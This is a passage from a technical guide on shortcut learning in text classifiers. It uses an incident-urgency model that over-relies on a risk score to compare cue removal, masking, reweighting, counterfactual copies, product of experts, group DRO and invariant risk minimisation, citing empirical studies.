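**Overlapping chunks.** The developer can instead split the report into pieces, classify each one and combine the answers. Three chunks of 510 tokens that overlap by 65 cover 1,400 tokens, and a short sentence at a boundary appears whole in at least one chunk. If the chunks' probabilities of "urgent" are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, their average is 0.37 and the report counts as not urgent. Taking the maximum gives 0.9, which suits a task where one alarming passage is enough to make a report urgent. The maximum also produces more false alarms. If each chunk of a harmless report had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a report with three chunks would have a 14% chance. The developer should therefore set a new probability threshold for the combined answer.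 Combining the chunks' outputs before computing the training loss also helps, because otherwise a chunk that contains only contact details gets the label "urgent" whenever its report does.

Khan and T got their best result without retraining from a version of this method that used windows of 312 tokens and took the answer from the most confident one. On long documents, it raised Laya's accuracy from 28% to 40%, compared with 33% for a 2,048-token limit, but it needed 6 to 11 passes through the network. Chunking also helped document search in *ItColBERT* (2026), where every document in one Italian collection was too long for the search models, which had processed only 20.2% of the collection's tokens. Splitting the documents and using each one's best chunk raised the share of all relevant documents that appeared in the top 100 results (recall) from 68.5% to 75.5%, again without retraining.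 *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a classifier for evasive answers that uses chunks mainly because they need less memory than a long-context model.

Keeping the first 255 tokens and the last 255 takes only one pass, but it leaves out the 890 in between. With Laya, keeping half from each end gave 34% accuracy. *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) describes a more elaborate system that reads two fixed windows of each document, but does not directly compare it with a model that reads everything.

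For some tasks, truncation does little harm. Sebők and colleagues sorted laws, speeches and news articles in five languages into policy topics such as education and health care. They fine-tuned Longformer, a model built for long inputs, with limits of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and found no significant difference. A larger model that read only 512 tokens did better than Longformer. The topic of a law about schools is usually clear from the first page, whereas the urgency of an incident may depend on one late sentence. The choice of training texts mattered more. On long texts, a model trained only on short ones had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.69, compared with 0.76 for a model trained on both.

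### Ratings in film reviews

Researchers have removed scores from text since the early days of sentiment classification. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan used film reviews from an internet newsgroup, with the reviewers' own star or number ratings as labels, so they didn't have to label any by hand. They then used a program to remove the ratings from the text. Their best classifier, which looked only at which words occurred, was right 82.9% of the time on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

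The IMDB reviews that Ross and colleagues and Pezeshkpour and colleagues used much later still contained ratings such as "7/10", and their classifiers partly relied on those ratings. Removing every rating is hard because reviewers also write "three stars", "a solid B" or "I'd give it a seven". Pang and colleagues had kept only reviews with stars or numbers because other rating styles varied too much for a program to extract, and a program that deletes ratings has the same problem.

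Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, also tested how well a person can infer ratings from the text of reviews. With the ratings removed, each of them read pairs of reviews by the same critic and judged which was more positive, or whether they were equal. They were always right when the ratings differed by at least one and a half stars, but only 69% of the time when they differed by half a star. One critic explained that his grade sometimes reflected an overall impression that was missing from his review. A model trained only on the text cannot learn that part of the label.

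### Deleting the words that produced the labels

In weak supervision, a developer labels documents with a crude rule instead of paying people to do it. For example, the rule might assign the topic "computers" to every document that contains the seed word "windows". Dong, Wang and Shang (2023) studied such labels in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art* and found that 11 to 32% were wrong, depending on the dataset. In one case, the rule assigned "computers" to a post about power windows in cars.

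The researchers trained a classifier and tried to keep only the reliable labels by selecting those it was most confident about. This worked badly because the classifier was confident whenever it saw a seed word. To test whether the number of wrong labels caused the problem, they made a comparison dataset with just as many errors, spread at random. On this dataset, confidence identified the correct labels well, so the problem came from the link between the seed words and the labels.

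To fix this, they deleted each label's seed words from its documents before training BERT. They kept the half of the labels with the highest confidence and used them to start five rounds of self-training, in which a classifier labels more documents and trains on its most confident answers. On a collection of newsgroup posts, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 86.4%. Starting from only the correct labels, which nobody could identify in practice, would have given 90.6%.

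Dong and colleagues also tried deleting words at random, for cases where nobody knows the seed words. Suppose a document has one seed word and 27 other words that indicate its topic. Deleting each word with probability 0.9 removes the seed word 90% of the time and leaves at least one of the others 94% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁷), so both happen about 85% of the time. Random deletion gave 84.4% on the newsgroup posts. It didn't significantly improve results for labels that another method had assigned by similarity of meaning, since those labels didn't depend on particular words.

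Deletion helped here even though the deleted words had produced the labels, because the rule's mistakes were mostly unrelated to the rest of the text. If a seed word causes a post about cars to be labeled as computers, nothing else in the post supports that label, so a classifier trained without the seed word is likely to give it a low probability. Labels computed from a risk score would be harder to correct this way, because the classifier could learn to reproduce their mistakes from other parts of the text, such as the site's name.

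### Why accuracy falls

The text-only model classifies 1,720 of the 2,000 test reports correctly (86%), which is 120 fewer than the original network and 100 fewer than the score-based rule. The text-only model gets far more of the conflict cases right, but overall accuracy alone would make the repair look like a mistake.

Some of the accuracy was lost because removing the score removed valid evidence. But blind labellers matched 97% of the labels from the text alone, so missing information can explain only about 3 of the 14 percentage points of error. The other 11 or so come from reports that the model misclassified but a person could have classified correctly. More labelled reports or a stronger language model may reduce those errors.

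Removing a cue can also lower accuracy when the cue adds no information at all. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this with a small linear model. Suppose the correct answer y depends on two features, and that the cue s depends on the same two:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

s = z₁ + αz₂

The values of z₁ and z₂ determine s. The training data consist of one example with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training finds the one with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent tends to do in linear models. Without s, the weights on z₁ and z₂ are 2 and 0, and the sum of squares is 4. With s, the model can put a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which reduces the sum to 2. It then predicts z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂.

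The training example says nothing about z₂, so the model without the cue gives it no weight. The model with the cue gives it a weight of α without ever having seen it matter. For a new example with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1, the correct answer is 4, and the models predict the following:

| | α = 2 | α = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the cue | 3 | −1 |
| Prediction with the cue | 4 | 0 |
| Prediction without the cue | 2 | 2 |

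Removing the cue hurts in the first column and helps in the second, even though the training data are identical. In the incident reports, z₂ could be a rare hazard such as a leaking battery. If the older system gives leaking batteries a high score, a network that sees the score can classify them correctly without learning anything about batteries, while a text-only model has to learn about them from the reports. If the older system scores them too low, removing the score helps. The effect depends on having too few training examples to cover all the features. Khani and Liang found that it shrank as they added data in an experiment with images of digits.

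### Which groups gain and lose

A small change in overall accuracy can hide large changes within groups. Khani and Liang also trained classifiers to detect toxic comments, using 500 labelled examples. In one version, they replaced 17 words for groups of people, such as "gay" and "Chinese", with a placeholder. Overall accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 89.0%, but among comments containing "gay", it fell by 40 points on the toxic ones and rose by 19 points on the harmless ones. The original classifier had presumably treated the word as a sign of toxicity, so it was often right about the toxic comments just because they contained it.

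The removal was still worthwhile by some measures. Among harmless comments, the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy for the 17 words shrank from 20.5 points to 1.8. If someone swapped the word in each comment for whichever of the 17 lowered accuracy most, the original classifier's accuracy would drop to 74.9%, while the new one's would stay at 89.0%. Part of the lost accuracy came from bad labels, since the human raters had marked "username is gay" as toxic.

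For the incident classifier, retraining on the text alone will probably reduce accuracy on urgent reports with mild wording and a high score. The original network classified them correctly because of the score, while the text-only model has to infer the urgency from the events the mild wording describes.

Khani and Liang propose recovering some of the accuracy with unlabelled examples. The original model labels them, and the new model trains on those labels without the cue. This raised accuracy on the toxic comments from 89.0% to 89.6%. This method would be a bad idea for the incident reports because the original network is wrong on 140 of the 180 conflict cases, so its labels would train the text-only model to predict the score from the text.

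Their theory also predicts that removing one cue can make a model depend more on another. In an example with two misleading cues, the model gives each a weight of 2/3, and removing one raises the other's weight to 1. The text-only model could likewise rely more on the length of a report or the name of the site.

### What the remaining text reveals about the score

A site's name can also be a proxy, meaning something left in the text from which the classifier can guess a removed cue. If one site has a terrible record, the classifier can learn almost as much from its name as from the deleted score. The job title of the person who signs the report might also be a proxy, as might the detailed style that staff adopt at a site under close inspection.

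The best-known study of the problem, *Bias in Bios* (2019), used almost 400,000 online biographies to train classifiers that predict which of 28 occupations a person has. The researchers deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", then tested whether the remaining text still revealed the person's gender. A simple word-based classifier predicted gender correctly 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% by chance. So many words were weakly related to gender that deleting them all wasn't feasible.

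Before the deletions, the word-based classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Gaps of this kind shrank after the deletions, and overall accuracy stayed about the same, but some occupations still had large gaps. *What's in a Name?* (2019) reports that a further method for reducing bias had less effect on biographies without names and pronouns, probably because most of the information about gender and race was already gone.

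The developer of the incident classifier can run the same test by training a second classifier to predict from the cleaned text whether the deleted score was 70 or more. Urgent reports usually have high scores, so high accuracy might mean only that the text reveals how urgent the incident is, as it should. Someone who knew only the correct label could correctly guess which side of the threshold the score was on for 91% of the reports. *TaCo* (2023) makes the same point about the biographies. Occupation alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy, so even a perfect and unbiased occupation classifier reveals that much about gender.

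*Bias in Bios* avoided this problem by using equal numbers of men and women from each occupation. For the incident reports, the developer would take equal numbers of high and low scores within each label. The smallest groups are the two kinds of conflict case, with about 450 reports each in the training data and 90 each in the test set. Taking that many from each of the four groups gives 1,800 reports for training the second classifier and 360 for testing it. The label then no longer helps predict the score, and guessing would be right between 45% and 55% of the time. If the second classifier gets 230 of the 360 right, or 64%, the text contains information about the score beyond what the label provides.

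Even a result above 50% doesn't prove a fault. Among urgent reports, a large fire probably gets a higher score than a small leak, so an honest description of the incident helps to predict the score. The text-only model may also not use that information. A result near 50% isn't conclusive either, since a stronger classifier might do better.

If the text-only model performs well, the developer can check which words it relies on. If they describe the incident, nothing needs fixing. If they are site names, the developer can swap the names between reports and count how often the model changes its answer. If it changes often, the organisation has to decide whether a site's record ought to count. The developer can remove the names, as with the score, if it shouldn't. If it should, a current record of accidents at each site would be better evidence than whatever the model has learned from the name.

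## Keeping the score and changing the training data

The text-only model has no information about earlier accidents at a site if the report doesn't mention them. A developer who thinks those accidents should count can keep the score in the input and change the training data so that the network also has to use the text. Masking, reweighting and edited copies all work this way. A two-part model instead trains a network on the text alone and adds the score afterwards.

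### Hiding the score in some of the training examples

Score masking hides the score in a random share of the training examples:

1. Choose a masking rate, such as 50%.
2. Whenever a report comes up in training, replace its number with the word "missing" at that rate, and delete any restatement of the score from the text. Draw again on each pass through the data, so that the network usually gets the same report both with and without its score.
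3. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on these inputs.
4. In use, leave in every score that exists and write "missing" where there is none.

The masking rate sets how much of the training uses the text alone. In the two-cue model, fitting the score reduced the pull on the text weight from 0.36 to 0.12. A masked example has no score to fit, so its pull stays at 0.36 until the model starts to learn the text. At a rate of 50%, the average pull is therefore 0.24, twice what it was without masking. A rate of 100% gives the text-only model. Very high rates leave the network few examples for learning to weigh a score against a text that contradicts it. At 90%, only about 90 of the 900 conflict cases show their score on any one pass.

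The developer writes "missing" so that the network can distinguish a hidden score from a real one. If the developer wrote 0 instead, more than half of all inputs would have a score of 0, about 30% of them urgent, and the network would learn to treat 0 as uninformative even when a site really scored 0. Filling the gap with another report's score would also make the network discount real scores. The score would point to the right label in about three quarters of the training examples instead of 91%, and the network couldn't distinguish the genuine scores from the substitutes.

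In networks that combine images, sound and text, the same technique is called modality dropout. *Solution to the 10th ABAW Expression Recognition Challenge* (2026), for example, describes a system that hides the video in some training samples to prevent over-reliance on one type of input. *3MDiT* (2025), on video generation, replaces a dropped caption with a reserved vector, which serves the same purpose as the word "missing". Without this kind of training, models can perform worse when inputs are missing. *Dual-Stream Cross-Modal Representation Learning via Residual Semantic Decorrelation* (2025) replaced missing inputs with zeros in models that hadn't been retrained to handle them. With inputs masked at a rate of 0.5, the area under the ROC curve fell by 2.9 points for the paper's own model and 4.7 for a baseline.

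Masking should resemble the way scores go missing in use. *Sequential Modality Dropout for Robust Multi-Modal Sequential Recommendation* (2026) makes this point about shopping catalogues, where whole product categories tend to lack pictures or descriptions. The developer should also remove the score from the raw text, before a language model processes it. In *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026), a sentiment model looked better than it was when the researchers hid words only after a language model had processed the sentence, because the remaining positions still held traces of the hidden words.

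Masking doesn't always help. *The More, the Merrier* (2025) reports consistent gains on one dataset, but suggests that masking may hurt when a task needs all the information in the inputs. A bigger problem for the incident reports is that the score still agrees with the label 91% of the time wherever it's visible. The network can therefore lower its loss by learning to rely on the score when it's there and on the text when it isn't.

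With half the scores masked in training, the incident network classifies 1,822 of the test reports (91.1%) correctly, two more than the score-based rule and 18 fewer than the original network. If it gained correct classifications on the conflict cases, it lost 18 more than that on the other reports, so the developer has to count correct classifications separately for the two groups.

### Giving the conflict cases more weight

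Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by a chosen number, so that rare examples pull harder on the network. For the incident reports, the developer sorts the training data by label and by side of the threshold, then raises the weight of the conflict cases until each label has equal totals on both sides:

| Group | Reports | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, score 70 or more | 2,550 | 1 | 2,550 |
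| Urgent, score below 70 | 450 | 5.7 | 2,550 |
| Not urgent, score 70 or more | 450 | 14.6 | 6,550 |
| Not urgent, score below 70 | 6,550 | 1 | 6,550 |

The weights are 2,550 / 450 and 6,550 / 450. In the weighted data, 28% of the reports on each side of a score of 70 are urgent, so knowing the side no longer helps predict the label. The network can still use differences within a side, for example if reports scoring 95 are urgent more often than reports scoring 71.

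*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler formula that divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data. All four groups then count equally, but urgent reports carry half the total weight, so the incident network would answer "urgent" too often unless the developer raised the probability threshold for that answer.

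Either way, a few reports now carry much of the training. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 18,200² / 118,900 ≈ 2,800

The 900 conflict cases are 9% of the data but have half of the weight, and labelling errors are concentrated among them. If 1% of all labels were wrong at random, about 65 harmless low-score reports would be labelled "urgent" and make up 15% of the 450 urgent reports with low scores. About 25 urgent high-score reports would be labelled "non-urgent" and make up 6% of the non-urgent reports with high scores, where each counts as much as 15 ordinary reports. Having people check all 900 before training is worthwhile.

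Reweighting can also fail because a large network can memorise the training examples. Sagawa and colleagues trained image classifiers of increasing size on reweighted data to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was correlated with gender. On new pictures, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group. The largest networks misclassified more than 60% of theirs, despite making no errors on the training pictures. They had kept the shortcut for most pictures and memorised the exceptions. Once a network fits an example perfectly, its loss on that example is close to zero, so increasing the example's weight has almost no effect. BERT has over 100 million parameters, so it could easily memorise 900 conflict cases.

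Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding examples from the large groups worked much better for such networks, because the shortcut then no longer fits most of the data. For the incident reports, this would mean keeping 450 reports from each group, or 1,800 in all, and discarding 82% of the training data.

The choice between reweighting examples and discarding them seems to matter less for text. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods on BERT by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a classifier does worst. On online comments, ordinary training reached 61.3%, reweighting 72.0% and discarding 71.8%. On MNLI, with groups defined by label and by negation words, the figures in the same order were 67.6%, 69.6% and 68.9%, and a method that changes the loss did considerably better. They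 recommend trying discarding first because it trains faster and holds up better in long training runs, while reweighted networks needed careful early stopping.

Their most useful finding for a developer is that worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, when they chose the settings and the stopping point by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. Here the score and the label already define the groups, so the developer doesn't have to pay people to mark them, as many projects would. The developer can therefore stop training when accuracy on the conflict cases is best.

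If the score is valid evidence, full balance goes too far because it trains the network to ignore the score. One compromise is to use the square roots of the weights, which are 2.4 and 3.8. The odds ratio between high scores and urgency then falls from 82 to 9, rather than to 1 as it does with full balance, and the effective sample size is about 7,800. No formula gives the right compromise. Joshi and colleagues also warn that balancing won't make a classifier equally accurate in every group when the cue is necessary for the decision, so some gap on the conflict cases may remain whatever weights are used.

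When the data has many small cues instead of one score, Du and colleagues reduce each example's weight in proportion to how strongly its words correlate with one label.

Collecting more conflict cases avoids the small effective sample, but labelling reports at random would turn up only 90 in every 1,000. Labelling new reports on which the text-only model and the score-based rule disagree can narrow the search. If the model's errors were unrelated to those of the score, about 380 of every 1,000 such reports would be conflict cases. This method favours conflict cases that the text-only model already gets right, so adding some reports chosen at random is sensible. A weaker correlation in the training data is also not certain to improve a model. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared training data with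 10% and 90% spurious correlation and found that the higher level often, but not always, did harm.

### Copies with a new score and the old label

The developer can make conflict cases by editing existing reports instead of finding new ones. One way is to change the score and keep the label. For example, a program can copy an urgent report of a gas leak, change its score from 88 to 15, and add the copy to the training data, still labeled urgent. This takes little work and leaves the text unchanged.

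As in the paired test, changing the score can change the correct answer, which makes the original label wrong for the copy. A flickering light might be urgent at a site with two recent electrical fires and routine elsewhere, so a copy with the old label would add a false example to the training data. If the developer adds a copy of every report with the score changed, each label has equal numbers of high and low scores, and the network learns to ignore the score. The result is roughly the text-only model, but it takes twice as much computation to train.

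*Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) proposes labelling the edited copies according to the cue's real effect, defined as the average change in the correct label when the cue changes and everything else stays fixed. If moving the score above 70 would make another 10% of reports urgent, the labels of the edited copies should change at that rate.

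Estimating the effect is the hard part. Using the existing classifier's estimate would be circular, because its reliance on the score is the fault being repaired. The incident network changed 92% of its predictions when the score changed. Bansal and Sharma start from a classifier's estimate and correct it using its errors on the labelled data, giving more weight to examples with unusual combinations of cue and text. On film reviews with ratings and on toxic comments, they report higher accuracy than ordinary training, both overall and on the examples that break the correlation. For the incident reports, a more direct check is to have people label a few hundred reports with altered scores.

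### Copies with a new text and a new label

The other kind of copy keeps the score and changes the text until the opposite label is correct. The gas leak report with a score of 88 becomes a report of a suspected leak that turned out to be a cleaning product, labelled "not urgent". This is still legitimate when the score is evidence, as long as the edit makes the new label correct for a report with that score. Since the score agrees with the label in 91% of reports, editing 1,000 at random adds about 910 conflict cases, doubling the number in the training data.

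Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tested this with film reviews. They paid crowdworkers $0.65 per review to reverse its sentiment without unnecessary changes, which took about five minutes each. The whole study, which also covered sentence pairs, cost $10,778. They then trained BERT on 1,707 original reviews plus an edited version of each, and compared it with BERT trained on the same number of reviews, all original:

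| Test reviews | Originals and edited copies | Originals only |
|---|---|---|
| Original IMDB | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| Edited IMDB | 95.1% | 86.1% |
| Amazon products | 85.1% | 80.0% |
| Yelp | 89.4% | 85.3% |

Training on the copies made the classifier 1.7 points worse on ordinary film reviews. It improved on edited reviews partly because the training data contained similar edits, but that can't explain its gains on Amazon and Yelp.

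However, this design works less well for ratings, because the workers often changed the rating to match the new opinion, for instance from "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". This kept the reviews coherent but left the rating as good a predictor as before. For the incident reports, the developer should lock the score line and have editors change only the text below it.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a more general problem. To change labels quickly, editors rely on a few standard tricks. The words they leave unchanged appear with both labels, so the network can learn to ignore them. If most editors make an urgent report non-urgent by adding "false alarm", the network can learn to look for that phrase instead of using the description of the incident. Joshi and He prove that training a simple linear model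 on such incomplete edits can make it perform worse than training it without any edits.

They then trained RoBERTa on 700 sentence pairs and 700 edited copies, all made by inserting words. It was right on 79.3% of new insertion edits, compared with 74.9% for RoBERTa trained on the same number of unedited pairs. On edits that added or removed a negation, it was right 55.0% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the model trained on unedited pairs. Training on more varied edits gave better results, but on pairs from MNLI, another dataset, the copies helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. With the full training set, RoBERTa scored 70.0% with the copies and 73.8% without them, while BERT scored half a point higher with them. The copies also strengthened an old shortcut, linking "not" with contradiction, because the editors often created contradictions by adding "not".

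This is a serious objection to using edits to teach a network the whole task. It is weaker if the developer adds 1,000 varied copies to 10,000 ordinary reports, because the ordinary reports still contain all the cues that the editors overlooked.

### Having a language model write the copies

Language models have made such copies much cheaper to produce. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) starts from phrases that give away the label in SNLI, such as "nobody is", which always appeared with the label "contradiction". GPT-5-mini kept the sentence containing the phrase and rewrote the other sentence until a different label was correct. Two language-model judges had to approve each result. In the new pairs, each phrase occurs equally often with its old label and with another one, which is what locking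 the risk score would achieve.

The measure of success was consistency, the share of pairs in which the classifier gets both the original and the copy right. A classifier that uses only the unchanged sentence scores zero, as the score-based rule would on incident reports with a locked score. Jaimes trained the compact ELECTRA-Small on SNLI and then fine-tuned it further in two ways:

| Training | Original test data | Consistency |
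|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Then edited pairs only | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Then edited pairs mixed with original data | 88.4% | 81.0% |

The mixture had equal amounts of original data and edited copies, with a fresh random sample of the original data on every pass. It kept the whole gain in consistency and avoided most of the loss on ordinary data, so a developer has little reason to train on edited copies alone. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the same language model wrote the training and test copies, and the classifier may have learned patterns in that model's writing. Jaimes also used only 468 test pairs and didn't test on a separate collection, where Joshi and He had found the problem.

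Poor copies can lower accuracy. In *Macro* (2026), copies from one competing method lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2% on two datasets, while the paper's own method improved it on both. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Howard, Singer and colleagues argue that small edits produce simplistic changes, so they let a language model rewrite more freely. In some settings, their copies improved sentiment classifiers more than human edits did.

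The original incident network is unsuitable for checking the copies' labels, no matter who writes the copies. It kept 95% of its predictions when the text changed, so it would reject nearly every good copy as mislabeled.

### Combining the text and the score afterwards

A two-part model leaves the text-only model as it is and combines its output with the score in a small formula:

1. Split the 10,000 training reports into five parts. Train a text-only model on four of them, predict the fifth, and repeat until every report has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it.
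2. Convert each predicted probability p into log-odds, T = ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. Fit a logistic regression to the labels, with T and the score as its only inputs.
4. Train the final text-only model on all 10,000 reports and use it with the fitted formula.

Step 1 is necessary because a network is usually overconfident about reports it trained on. A regression fitted to its predictions on those reports would give the text too much weight.

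With H equal to 1 for a score of 70 or more and 0 otherwise, the formula is

log-odds of "urgent" = b₀ + b₁ × T + b₂ × H

The three numbers can be calculated by hand, assuming that the text-only model's probabilities are accurate and that the text and the score are independent among reports with the same label. Then b₁ is 1, b₂ is 4.4 (the logarithm of the odds ratio of 82), and b₀ is −1.8, the evidence from a low score.

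The formula shows anyone when the text outweighs the score. The gas smell, with a score of 15, counts as urgent if the text-only model gives it more than an 86% probability of being urgent. The broken vending machine, with a score of 88, counts as not urgent if that probability is below 7%. A similar formula roughly described the original network's behaviour when the developer varied the score from 0 to 100, but here the formula fully determines the decision. If the organisation finds 7% too strict, it can change the weights without retraining the network.

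The formula also gives the score more influence when the text is unclear. When the text alone gives a probability of 50%, a high score raises it to 93%, but it raises a probability of 2% only to 21%. Bansal and Sharma describe the same need in film reviews, where "8/10" helps a classifier with an ambiguous review but can mislead it about a plainly negative one.

In practice, the two assumptions won't hold exactly. If the text-only model recognises a dangerous site by its name, the site's record is counted in both T and H. The regression will reduce the weights to compensate on average, but it can't identify the reports where the record was counted twice.

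The formula also misses interactions, because a high score adds 4.4 to the log-odds whatever the report is about. A site's record of electrical fires should matter for a report about a flickering light but hardly at all for one about a vending machine. Even if a report explains that the old wiring behind the high score has since been replaced, the formula adds the full 4.4. The developer can add a separate score weight for each type of incident, but most of the evidence for those weights comes from the conflict cases. The training data contains 900 of these, so splitting them among ten types would leave about 90 for each. A single network that receives both the score and the text can in principle learn such interactions, but the original incident network received both and mostly relied on the score.

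## Changing the training objective or the trained model

A network that receives both the score and the text could learn when the score matters, but ordinary training did little to teach the incident network this. The developer can leave the data alone and change the loss so that relying on the score no longer reduces it. The developer can also repair the trained network by refitting its last layer or removing the score from its activations. Many of these methods were tested on cues that developers can't simply delete, such as the number of words two sentences share.

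### Product of experts

A product of experts pairs the main network with a second model that receives only the shortcut, which here is the risk score. During training, the two models' probabilities are multiplied for each label and the results rescaled to add up to 1:

p(y) = p_main(y) × p_score(y) / [sum of the same product over all labels]

The loss depends on the combined p, so it falls little when the main network learns what the score-only model already provides. After training, the developer discards the score-only model and uses only the main network to classify text.

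Take the gas smell with a score of 15, and suppose that the score-only model gives 0.91 to whichever label the score favours. The wrong label, "not urgent", then gets 0.91 and "urgent" gets 0.09. The main network starts at 0.5 for each label. The pull in this table is the gradient on the main network's log-odds, which equals 1 minus the probability of the correct label:

| | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
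|---|---|---|
| Conflict case: probability of correct label | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Conflict case: loss | 0.69 | 2.41 |
| Conflict case: pull | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Score is right: loss | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Score is right: pull | 0.50 | 0.09 |

A conflict case now contributes a gradient ten times as large as that of a report whose score is right. Conflict cases make up 9% of the data, so the two groups' total contributions are equal in size. For the main network's score weight, they cancel out (0.91 × 0.09 − 0.09 × 0.91 = 0). In ordinary training, the gradient on that weight started at a magnitude of 0.41.

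The method removes the competing signal from the score but doesn't strengthen the signal from the text. The pull on the text weight also falls, from 0.36 to 0.12, so training may take longer. If the main network learns the score anyway and also gives the wrong label a probability of 0.91, the product counts the score twice. The correct label then gets less than 0.01, the loss on the conflict case rises to 4.6, and the net pull on the score weight turns negative.

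The developer has to know the shortcut well enough to build a model of it. A risk score is easy to model, but it is also easy to delete from the main network's input. The method is more useful for a shortcut like word overlap, which the developer cannot remove from the input.

### Training on the groups or examples that go wrong

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group g currently does worst:

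minimise over the weights θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Group DRO gives each group a weight q_g. After each training step, it multiplies q_g by exp(η × L_g), where η is a step size and L_g is the group's loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the four incident groups start at 0.25 each, with losses of 1.5 and 1.2 on the two kinds of conflict case and 0.1 on the others. With η = 1, which is far larger than a realistic value, the new weights are 0.45, 0.33, 0.11 and 0.11. Unlike the fixed weights described earlier, these can fall again once the network improves on the conflict cases. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example and, like reweighting, stops helping once a large network has memorised the training data.

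"Just train twice" (JTT) needs no group labels for training. The developer trains an ordinary network, lists the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a new network with their losses multiplied by a number λ:

loss = [sum over examples the first network got right] + λ × [sum over examples it got wrong]

If the incident network made errors on the training reports at the same rate as on the test reports, the list would have 800 reports, including about 700 of the 900 conflict cases in the training data. Nobody would need to suspect the score to find them. But the list would also include mislabelled reports, and the first network has to stop training before it memorises the exceptions.

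Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, use a small network's errors differently. For each example xᵢ that the small network gets right, they pick an example xⱼ that it gets wrong and that has the same label. They then blend the main network's internal vectors h for the two:

z = (1 − λ) × h(xᵢ) + λ × h(xⱼ), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 0.5

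For example, an urgent report with a score of 88 might be blended with an urgent report with a score of 15. If a high score adds +1 along some direction and a low score adds −1, the blend has a value of 1 − 2λ along that direction, or 0.5 on average, where λ is the weight on the low-scoring report. Blending therefore halves the score's signal but keeps whatever the two reports share because they are both urgent.

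The method raised average accuracy outside the training distribution from 50.7% with ordinary training to 67.1% on three tasks that compare two texts. Group DRO reached 63.2%, training twice 62.2% and product of experts 61.0%. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by only 0.4 points. The gains also appeared in larger models, including one with 3 billion parameters. However, these results come from the method's inventors, and the method depends on the small network making the right mistakes.

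### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a shortcut by checking whether its reliability varies. The developer divides the training data into environments, such as regions or years, and penalises a network whose output would need a different scale in each one. The usual version minimises

sum over environments e of [R_e + λ × (slope of R_e with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

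Here R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w is a dummy number that multiplies the network's output before it is converted into a probability. If multiplying the output by slightly more or less than 1 would lower the loss in some environment, the slope of R_e with respect to w isn't zero at w = 1, which adds a penalty to the training loss.

Suppose the risk score is right for 70% of reports in one region and 90% in another. A network that uses only the score and fits the combined data assigns 80% probability to the label the score indicates. That is too confident for the first region and not confident enough for the second, so the slopes are +0.14 and −0.14. With λ = 100, the penalty is about 3.8, while the two regions' losses add up to 1.0. If the network instead uses a text cue that is right for 86% of reports in both regions, and assigns 86% probability to the label the cue indicates,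 the penalty is zero.

The developer therefore doesn't have to name the shortcut, but does need environments in which its reliability differs. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested whether it also matters why the shortcut predicts the label. They created three kinds of shortcut:

- The label produces the cue, as when a manager's "urgent" raises the archived score.
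- A hidden common cause affects both, as a site's history might affect both score and urgency.
- The data collection favours examples in which cue and label agree.

They tried each kind on book reviews, news articles and film plots, training a single linear layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. On test data where the cue pointed to the wrong label, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. The largest gain was on film plots with a cue produced by the label, where accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.8%. On data where the cue still worked, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points worse. A developer could expect much smaller gains if the cue rarely conflicts with the correct label in use.

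The researchers also used biographies from *Bias in Bios*. They chose pairs of professions and made gender match the typical profession in 99% of one environment and 80% of the other. When the association was reversed at test time, IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs from 43.4% to 78.8%. The gain was larger for similar professions, which a classifier is more likely to tell apart by gender. But IRM reached only 47.1% on attorneys and paralegals, which is below chance for two labels.

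A test with actors' names in film reviews shows what the penalty costs:

| | Ordinary training | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Name agrees with the review | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| No name added | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name contradicts the review | 57.4% | 67.1% |

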